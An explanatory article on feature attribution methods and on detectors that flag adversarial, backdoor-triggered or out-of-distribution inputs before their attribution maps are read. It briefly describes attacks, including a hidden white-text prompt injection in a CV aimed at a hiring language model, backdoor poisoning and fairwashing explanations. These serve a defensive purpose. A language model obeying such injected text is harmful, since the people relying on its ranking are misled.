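# Detecting Tampered or Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Neural Networks Before Feature Attribution

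## What are feature attribution, tampered inputs and out-of-distribution inputs?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to it. The set of scores is called an attribution map. Doctors, auditors and developers read these maps to find out why a model graded a scan as diseased or turned down a loan. The methods return a map for any input, including tampered inputs, which somebody altered to mislead the model, and out-of-distribution inputs, which don't resemble the training data. Maps of such inputs can mislead readers, so it makes sense to check each input first with a detector, a procedure that scores how abnormal an input is.

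### Classifiers, logits and activations

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network the input passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are the activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. For class *c* with logit $S_c$,

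$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax converts logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, not their overall level. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities also have to sum to 1. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. The network has no class for faces, so it divides the full probability among dishes.

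An attribution method can explain either the logit or the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the logit for generating images typical of a class, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

### Gradients

The attribution method that takes the least computation uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with each input value. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel of the image *I* counts. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass computes them all.

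A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes around the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this is a problem using a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so attribution based on the gradient gives *x* no credit, even though *x* is the only input that could have raised the output from 0.

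### Removing features

Another approach is to delete a feature, run the model again and measure how much the output falls. Leave-one-out does this for one feature at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the image version, occlusion, which covers parts of an image and tracks the classifier's output.

A network usually cannot run on an input with a missing feature, so an attribution method that removes a feature usually has to replace it with something. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) brought 26 published methods into one framework and found that much of the variation among them comes from how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine, and how they condense the results into one score per feature. Some methods replace the feature with zeros or a neutral value. Others average the output over values taken from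 a dataset, and a few retrain the model without the feature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many features at once. LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. For images, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and LIME removes a patch by turning it grey. The scores can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. In one example from the paper, a classifier for telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that its predictions relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99%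 of those were in the atheism class.

Leave-one-out attribution scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is removed, but these scores may not add up to the output. For example, let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, take the input (2, 3), and remove a feature by setting it to zero. Removing either feature drops the output from 6 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 6, and the scores add up to 12, twice the output.

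Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, solved this with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, considers every order in which the features could join the input, records how much each feature changes the output at the moment it joins, and averages:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

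Here *N* is the set of all *d* features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. If absence in the toy model again means zero, whichever feature joins second adds the whole 6, so each receives 3. In SHAP itself, absence means that the feature's value is unknown, so the scores account for the difference between the model's average prediction and its actual output. Exact calculation requires a lot of computation because *d* features have $2^d$ subsets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Larger inputs, such as images, need approximation.

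### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but collected it along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$, the input from which it measures contributions, to the actual input $x$. The score of feature *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

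where α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front of it is the distance that the feature has travelled. In the flat example above, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so *x* now gets full credit for the change of 1.

The scores have a property called completeness. They sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the reference input:

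$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To prove this, let $g(\alpha)$ be the model's output at position $\alpha$ on the line. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ is the sum over all features of the partial derivative times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating the derivative from 0 to 1 gives the change in output, and integrating the sum term by term gives the scores, so the scores add up to the change in output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the scores' total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

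In the toy model the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the reverse. From the reference input (0, 0), the path to (2, 3) is (2α, 3α), and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

The total is 6, which matches 6 − 0. From the reference input (1, 1) the path is (1 + α, 1 + 2α), and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 3$$

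The total is 5, which matches 6 − 1. The model, input and output are the same in both calculations, but the two features had equal attributions in the first, and $x_2$ has the larger one in the second. Sarpong and Commey find a larger difference when they attribute the same product at the input (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the two features receive equal attributions, while starting from (1, 0), the second feature receives all of the attribution because the first doesn't change. Each result is correct for its starting point.

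Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features, so methods can divide it differently even when they use the same reference input. For the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) at the input (1, 3), measured from (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the whole total to $x_1$, while the Shapley value assigns half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". A correct total is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed.

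### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature usually calls the reference input the baseline. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines it as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. Other options in the survey by Sarpong and Commey include the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random draws from the training set. The choice affects the map in ways a reader may not notice. Because each pixel's score is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that is already black scores exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the model depends on it.

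People who monitor systems for anomalies also use the word "baseline" for the record of normal operation against which they compare new events. This baseline is a collection of inputs that should cover the full variety of normal ones, whereas a good reference input carries no information. A black image, for example, can serve as a reference input but would probably count as an anomaly in a collection of normal inputs. From here on, *reference input* means the starting point of an attribution method, and *reference data* means the set of normal inputs that a detector uses for comparison. One dataset can serve both purposes, for instance when an analyst computes SHAP's average prediction over the detector's reference data.

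### Kinds of abnormal input

The term *abnormal input* covers both tampered and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A tampered input is one that someone has deliberately changed to alter the model's output or its explanation. An OOD input comes from a different source or kind of data than the training data.

The best-known tampered input is the adversarial example, which contains a small, often invisible change computed to cause an error. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat as a truck after faint noise is added, though any person would still see a cat. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes how an attacker with full access to the model finds this noise by optimisation, using the network's gradients. Gradient attribution displays derivatives of much the same kind.

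An attacker using a visible patch changes one area of the input as conspicuously as necessary. In an experiment that NIST cites, researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. A trigger can look just like a patch, but it activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the model during training, typically by slipping altered examples into the data. NIST's example is a square of white pixels that makes a poisoned model output the attacker's chosen class. A patch requires no interference with training because it exploits a weakness in a normally trained network.

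Someone can tamper with a language model's input just by inserting ordinary text into a document. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text to a CV to tell the employer's language model to rank them first. NIST calls this prompt injection, and it is possible because the application combines untrusted text and trusted instructions in one prompt.

Most OOD inputs arise without an attacker. Some belong to a class that the training data did not contain, like the selfie in the food classifier. Researchers call this semantic shift. Others belong to a familiar class but look different because recording conditions have changed, which is a form of covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection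 and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each case: a bicycle that is an unknown category to the system, and a system that has to work at night among familiar categories. Covariate shift is routine in hospitals. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group among the things that vary, often because the images come from different centres.

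Whether a detector should flag a night-time street is debatable. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still gives the right answer, and focus detection on new classes, for which the model has no right answer. For attribution, flagging only new classes seems too lenient, because a reader of the map wants to know about both kinds of change.

Adversarial examples, patches, triggers and inserted text are deliberate, while new classes and changed conditions are normally accidental. It is not always possible to tell which is which from the pixels. NIST reports on a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of computed noise. A page blurred by a fraudster looks much the same as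 one blurred by a poor camera. The terms also overlap, since Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as a form of covariate shift, which makes them OOD inputs.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input an abnormality score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of abnormal inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Suppose four normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four abnormal inputs score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags three of the four abnormal inputs and no normal ones. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags all four abnormal inputs but also one of the four normal ones.

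To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one. In the example, the abnormal input scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.94. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

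Papers differ in which inputs they call positive. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive, so a "false positive" is an abnormal input mistaken for a normal one. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but the false positive rate is not, so readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing these rates.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms in daily use, where abnormal inputs may be rare. For example, if 10 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will flag nine or ten of them, along with about 500 normal inputs.

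## What goes wrong when an abnormal input is explained without a check?

An attribution map of an abnormal input can mislead its reader in three ways. The model's prediction may be wrong, in which case even a faithful map only shows how the model reached it. The map may be unfaithful, because many attribution methods run the model on altered copies of the input that are unlike anything in the training data. Or an attacker may have altered the input to change the map without changing the prediction. One input can have all three problems, and fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

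### Faithful maps of wrong decisions

When a food classifier labels a selfie as a pancake, a faithful attribution map shows which parts of the face raised the "pancake" score. This helps someone debugging the classifier, but it doesn't show a user what is in the photograph, and the map has the same format as one for a real pancake.

Errors in medicine are harder to spot. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes classifiers that read chest X-rays about as well as radiologists on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data. At another hospital they often do worse, partly because they learned features of a site or its equipment instead of signs of disease. Many of these errors are silent, meaning the wrong output looks no less confident than a correct one. Attribution maps are the usual remedy, but the paper describes the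 evidence for them as thin. It reports no known earlier work that tested whether explanations catch individual errors better than the model's own confidence does after a real change of hospital.

Completeness, the property that the scores sum to the change in output, also holds for adversarial examples, so a developer cannot detect them by checking the sum. The proof by Sundararajan and colleagues requires only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere and places no condition on the input.

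Consider a linear model of an image with 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Half the pixels have a weight of 0.01 and half a weight of −0.01, and the model answers "yes" if the output is above zero. In one image the positively weighted pixels are all 0.49 and the others 0.51, so the output is

$$0.01 \times (5000 \times 0.49 - 5000 \times 0.51) = -1$$

and the answer is "no". An attacker now raises every pixel in the first group by 0.02 and lowers every pixel in the second by 0.02. The output becomes +1 and the answer "yes". Measured from a black image, whose output is 0, integrated gradients gives each pixel its weight times its value. The scores in the first group go from 0.0049 to 0.0051, and those in the second from −0.0051 to −0.0049. They add up to −1 before the attack and +1 after it, exactly as completeness requires. Each score has changed by only about 4%, so a reader comparing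 the two maps would probably see no difference.

Deep networks are not linear, so an attack may disturb their attribution maps more than it would disturb a linear model's. If the attribution method satisfies completeness by design, the attributions will still add up to the correct total. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the completeness check trivial for such methods, and passing it is no evidence that the input is normal.

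### Queries far from the training data

Suppose two features are equal in every training example, $x_1 = x_2$. Three models that compute $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then give identical outputs on any data where this holds, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) covers the general case, in which the data lie on a surface inside a larger input space. Two models can agree everywhere on the surface while their gradients differ arbitrarily in the directions that lead away from it.

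Removing a feature moves the input in such a direction. At the normal input (2, 2), all three models output 2. When $x_2$ is set to zero, they output 2, 0 and 20, so leave-one-out gives $x_2$ a score of 0, 2 or −18. The training data determined none of these scores. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behaviour on such queries as "extrapolation, not interpretation". An OOD input makes the problem worse because the model's output is already an extrapolation before any feature is removed. At (3, 1), for example, the three models output 3, 1 and 21.

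The scores accurately describe the function that the network computes, since it outputs 20 at (2, 0). But most readers want to know how the model uses the features of the case they are examining, and its output for an impossible case is poor evidence of that.

A detector that checks only the original input gives no protection here, because it could correctly pass (2, 2) and never check (2, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues raised a related concern about Shapley values, which are calculated by mixing features of the input with those of the reference input. Some of these mixtures may be very different from anything in training, and the researchers speculated that this could produce artifacts. One remedy is to replace the removed features with realistic values from a generative model, though someone then has to verify that model too.

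The owner of a model can also exploit these queries. Sarpong and Commey recount an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a model discriminates on real data but gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that the two methods create, so the explanations look fair. Because the tampering is in the model, a check on the incoming data would not detect it.

Tests of faithfulness run into the same difficulty, because many of them delete the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. The output may fall because information was lost or because the edited image is unlike the training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value used to replace the deleted features. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, also warns that fixed replacement values can confound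 the results. Retraining the model on the edited images removes most of this problem. When researchers did this, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking of features.

### Manipulated maps

Two papers from the late 2010s showed that someone can change an attribution map without changing the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) compared maps for 512 correctly classified photographs before and after small changes to the pixels. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through the layers relative to a reference input. The predicted label stayed the same, and the confidence hardly changed. In one photograph of a truck, they shifted the map's emphasis to a cloud above the truck.

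When random noise changed each pixel value by 8, which is barely visible, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This figure somewhat overstates the effect on a human reader, because the changes were mostly local and the maps kept their overall shape. Deliberately computed changes did much more harm than random noise. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

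Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target they chose. In their opening example, the map of an ordinary photograph contains the message that the explanation was manipulated. The manipulation worked with six attribution methods, four network architectures and two datasets. In the main experiment, on 100 images per method, every classification stayed the same and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

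The reason is geometric. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the output constant and turns the gradient a long way. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.01 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree. On a circle of radius 0.01 the same step turns it by 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound of this form for smooth networks:

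$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(p, p_0)$$

Here *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d(p, p_0)$ is the distance between the two inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood.

A ReLU network's output surface is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has a kink wherever the two features are equal. Its output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also moves all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. Its scores add up to 1 at both points, so completeness holds on a manipulated input too. The Shapley value, with absent features set to zero, changes only slightly, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

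Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the attribution method still works correctly in such cases. The gradient accurately describes the network's sensitivity at each input, but that sensitivity changes abruptly between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a similar point against the usual stability tests, which assume that a model treats two inputs alike if they look alike or have similar numerical values. If the model treats them differently, a faithful map should change.

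Ghorbani and colleagues also measured, on 1,000 small images, the angle between the input change that most disturbs the map and the one that most disturbs the prediction. They conclude that the map's vulnerability can be largely independent of the prediction's. A detector tuned to attacks on the prediction may therefore miss an attack on the map, because the label and confidence look normal.

Smoothing makes attribution maps harder to manipulate. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a rounded version when computing the map, left the prediction unchanged, and recovered the original map from manipulated images. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) had a comparable effect but typically needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, although this proved much harder.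 *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a guarantee, for 12 attribution methods, that no change below a certain size will alter the certified map. The guarantee covers small pixel changes, but not a new kind of object or a new scanner. It also doesn't correct the prediction, so the certified map of a misclassified image still explains the wrong class.

Maps can also change without an attacker. *AtomEx* (2026) added noise to images of beagles and compared the highlighted regions before and after, using only the 43 images on which the model's decision stayed the same. It measured overlap as the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. For Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a layer's activations and gradients, the overlap was 0.66 with mild noise and 0.48 with stronger noise. Integrated gradients scored 0.58 and 0.39. Attention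 rollout, a method for transformers, the type of network used in this experiment, scored higher, at 0.94 and 0.83.

The stability of an explanation depends on the network as well as the method. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had an instability score of 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on one transformer, but was as stable as Grad-CAM on another transformer. Someone who sees an attribution map change sharply after a slight change to the input therefore needs to know how much that method's maps normally change on that network before suspecting an attack.

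### Can people see that something is wrong?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether attribution maps reveal various faults, including inputs from outside the training data. For each of 190 small grey pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, they compared the map from a model trained on clothing with the map from a model trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. They repeated the comparison for 15 attribution methods.

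The maps were compared using structural similarity and rank correlation. Structural similarity measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical, while rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

| Attribution method | Similarity, digit model | Rank correlation, digit model | Similarity, ImageNet model | Rank correlation, ImageNet model |
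|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

For gradients and integrated gradients, the maps from the wrong model looked quite similar to those from the right one, even though they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders. A map of a shirt can apparently look reasonable even when the model was trained only on digits. Part of the similarity may come from the images themselves. Fashion-MNIST images have black backgrounds, and integrated gradients with a black reference input gives those pixels a score of zero whichever model is used.

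Not every method fit this pattern. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, kept a rank correlation of 0.51 on the digit model. This is weak evidence in its favor, since Adebayo and colleagues also found that its maps barely change when random numbers replace the weights in a network's higher layers. Another method's maps had a similarity of only 0.12 on the ImageNet model, so a reader might have noticed the difference.

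The same paper includes a study in which 54 people played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, and gave a reason. The maps came from gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and a sound model received median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 respectively. In the out-of-distribution condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that the model had not been trained on. People declined to recommend the model because the labels were wrong, not because of the maps.

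The maps influenced people most when a model had learned to recognise the background instead of the animal. Most participants said that this model's map did not highlight what they expected. Even so, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. Participants rejected a model trained on partly mislabelled examples more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, again mostly because of its predictions.

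Wrong labels are relatively easy to spot when the images show dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on the predictions in a task they know nothing about. A patient looking at a scan, or a doctor outside their specialty, might be unable to judge the label and might see nothing wrong with the attribution map.

A more basic limit is that the comparison of maps is between different models on one input, whereas a detector has to distinguish normal from abnormal inputs on a single model. The near-zero rank correlations therefore do not show that the map of an OOD input has recognisable statistics. Computing these correlations also requires a second model trained on the right data, and anyone who had that model would use it instead of the first.

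### Attribution quality under distribution shift

More recent work keeps the model fixed and changes the images. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and three shifted sets: photographs from another bird collection, pictures of 50 kinds of non-animal objects, and the CUB birds with noise and geometric distortions. The attribution methods it tests select a small group of image regions that best account for the prediction.

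The researchers judged the selection using insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from an uninformative image and adds regions in order of importance while tracking the probability of the predicted class. A good order makes the probability rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. Deletion removes regions from the full image in the same order, and a small area is better. Gupta and colleagues also tried an improved method that favours regions where the model's response stays stable under small changes to its weights.

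| Images | Insertion, existing method | Deletion, existing method | Insertion, improved method | Deletion, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.725 | 0.027 | 0.737 | 0.027 |
| Other bird collection | 0.523 | 0.017 | 0.556 | 0.016 |
| Non-animal objects | 0.311 | 0.026 | 0.349 | 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB birds | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.380 | 0.017 |

With the existing method, the insertion score fell by 28% on the other birds, 57% on the objects and 49% on the distorted birds. The improved method recovered only a little of the loss. In a second experiment, on a model that locates objects in photographs, an existing method's insertion score fell from 0.351 on normal images to 0.044 on distorted ones. The improved version raised the score on distorted images to 0.088, but it worsened the deletion score in most of the comparisons on this task.

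Gupta and colleagues interpret the falling insertion scores as a loss of reliability. The deletion scores don't fit this interpretation well, because they also fell on all three shifted sets of the bird experiment, and a lower deletion score is supposed to mean a better map. A simpler explanation for at least part of both changes is that the model is less confident on unfamiliar images, which shrinks the areas that both scores measure. Suppose that for two images, inserting the first quarter of the regions raises the probability steadily to its final value, where it stays. The maps are then equally good, and the insertion score is 0.875 times the final probability. If the final probability is 0.9 for a normal image and 0.5 for a shifted one, the scores are 0.79 and 0.44. Dividing each score by the model's output on the whole image would help separate map quality from confidence, but the paper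 reports the raw scores.

The paper also shows maps of unfamiliar birds that highlight fragments and bits of background. Such a map looks bad, but it may be faithful if the model used the background. The evidence so far makes it plausible that explanations lose faithfulness under shift, but doesn't establish how much. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) provides some support from a different kind of explanation. It finds that explanations that break a network's activations into learned directions generally lose faithfulness on OOD inputs.

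*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that methods for abstaining on uncertain inputs protect the prediction but not the explanation, and that almost no one certifies that attributions are faithful under stated operating conditions.

### Should flagged inputs go unexplained?

If an attribution map of an abnormal input is easy to misread, one could withhold it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes that when a model is uncertain about an input because it lacks relevant training data, the user should be told this as the explanation instead of being shown a map. In one example, the attribution for a glass sample in a tabular dataset ranked barium content and refractive index highest, and the sample was an outlier on both.

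*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) instead withholds explanations based on their quality. It trains a rejector on automatic measures and human judgments, and provides a dataset of 1,050 explanations with five human ratings each. This rejector could let an abnormal input through if its explanation is good, and could also reject poor explanations of normal inputs.

An investigator may still want an attribution map for an input because it is abnormal. After a phishing page gets past a classifier, a security analyst needs to know which parts of the page the classifier relied on. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) describes a comparable case in robotics, though its method scores whole disturbances instead of pixels. A robot had to put a cube in a bowl under bad conditions, and the method estimated how much each condition contributed to failure. Near-darkness received 0.96,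 fog 0.56, blur 0.27 and an extra object 0.03, all close to the effects measured in experiments. With these scores, an engineer would start with the lighting and leave the extra object alone. A system that refused to explain abnormal inputs would not have provided the scores.

Maps can also help explain why a model abstained from a prediction. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly labeled all the monkey pictures in the training data. The network learned to abstain on monkeys, and the maps for its abstentions highlighted typical monkey features. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025), attribution scores were noisier for the cancer reports on which the classifier abstained. The scores for the possibly correct and incorrect classes overlapped heavily, which is consistent with abstaining.

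The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different readers. A patient or loan applicant will probably take a map as a reason to accept the decision, so a plain warning may serve them better. An engineer wants to know what the model did with a strange input, and the map can help show this even though the decision was wrong. A check can therefore label the explanation instead of blocking it. The label should state the suspected type of abnormality. If tampering is suspected, the map may also be manipulated, and the analyst should compare it with a smoothed one. If the image comes from an unfamiliar scanner, manipulation is unlikely, and the greater concern is whether the method's queries make sense for such an image.

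## How can a detector tell that an input is unlike the training data?

Most detectors for OOD inputs compute an abnormality score from the classifier's probabilities, its logits or the activations of its last hidden layer, so they don't need a separate network. Researchers call these detectors post-hoc because a developer can add one to a trained classifier without retraining it. Many current detectors build on four scores published between 2017 and 2022. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more abnormal input, but papers often use the opposite sign.

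### Softmax confidence

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced the simplest score in 2017. It subtracts the highest class probability from 1:

$$a(x) = 1 - \max_c P_c(x)$$

A classifier is often less confident about unfamiliar inputs, so many of them get a higher score than normal inputs. But it can be confident about an input that fits none of its classes, like the selfie that the food classifier labels as a pancake.

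### Energy

Suppose a food classifier with three classes returns logits of (10, 7, 6) for a pancake and (4, 1, 0) for a selfie. The differences are the same, so the top probability is 0.94 in both cases and the softmax score can't separate the two images. But the selfie's logits are all six points lower, which suggests that it matches none of the classes well. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

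$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c \exp S_c(x)$$

For the selfie, the sum is $e^4 + e^1 + e^0 \approx 58.3$. Its logarithm is 4.07, so the energy is −4.07. For the pancake, the logarithm is 10.07, so the energy is −10.07. The selfie has the higher energy, so it counts as more abnormal.

The two scores are closely related, since

$$\log \max_c P_c = \max_c S_c + E$$

For the selfie this gives 4 − 4.07, and for the pancake 10 − 10.07, so both come to −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. The two inputs have different energies, but adding the largest logit cancels the difference exactly. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the log-sum-exp always exceeds the largest logit, by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. With three classes, that limit is 1.1, so energy mostly measures how high the largest logit is.

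Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, then measured the share of OOD images that also passed. This share is the *miss rate*, which papers usually call FPR@95 because they count normal inputs as positive. Averaged over six OOD datasets, the miss rate was 51% with softmax and 33% with energy. The average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

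Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of training examples. The usual training loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The overall level of the logits is therefore a by-product of training and may be informative in some networks but not others.

### Mahalanobis distance

The other two scores compare the input's activations with those of the training data. The activations of the last hidden layer form a vector, φ(*x*), and inputs of the same class tend to have similar vectors. Kimin Lee and colleagues used this in 2018 to detect both OOD inputs and adversarial examples. Their detector first averages the vectors of each class in the training data, which gives a mean $\mu_c$. It then computes a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the vectors usually lie from their class means in each direction. All classes share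 this matrix. The score is the squared distance from the new input to the nearest class mean:

$$a(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix scales each deviation by what is normal in that direction. Take two activations, class means at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and variances of 1 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation. For an input at (1, 2), the squared distances to the two means are

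$$\frac{(1-0)^2}{1} + \frac{(2-0)^2}{0.25} = 17, \qquad \frac{(1-4)^2}{1} + \frac{(2-0)^2}{0.25} = 25$$

If the vectors of a class follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, 99% of them lie within a squared distance of 9.21. The smaller distance, 17, exceeds this limit, so the detector flags the input. An input at (−2, 1) has the same straight-line distance from (0, 0), but its score is 4 + 4 = 8 and it passes, because more of its deviation is in the direction where the class normally varies.

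A detector that relied on softmax confidence would miss the flagged input. If both classes are equally common, a classifier that knew their distributions exactly would give the first class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-(25-17)/2})$, or 0.98. The second activation adds 16 to both distances, so it doesn't change this probability.

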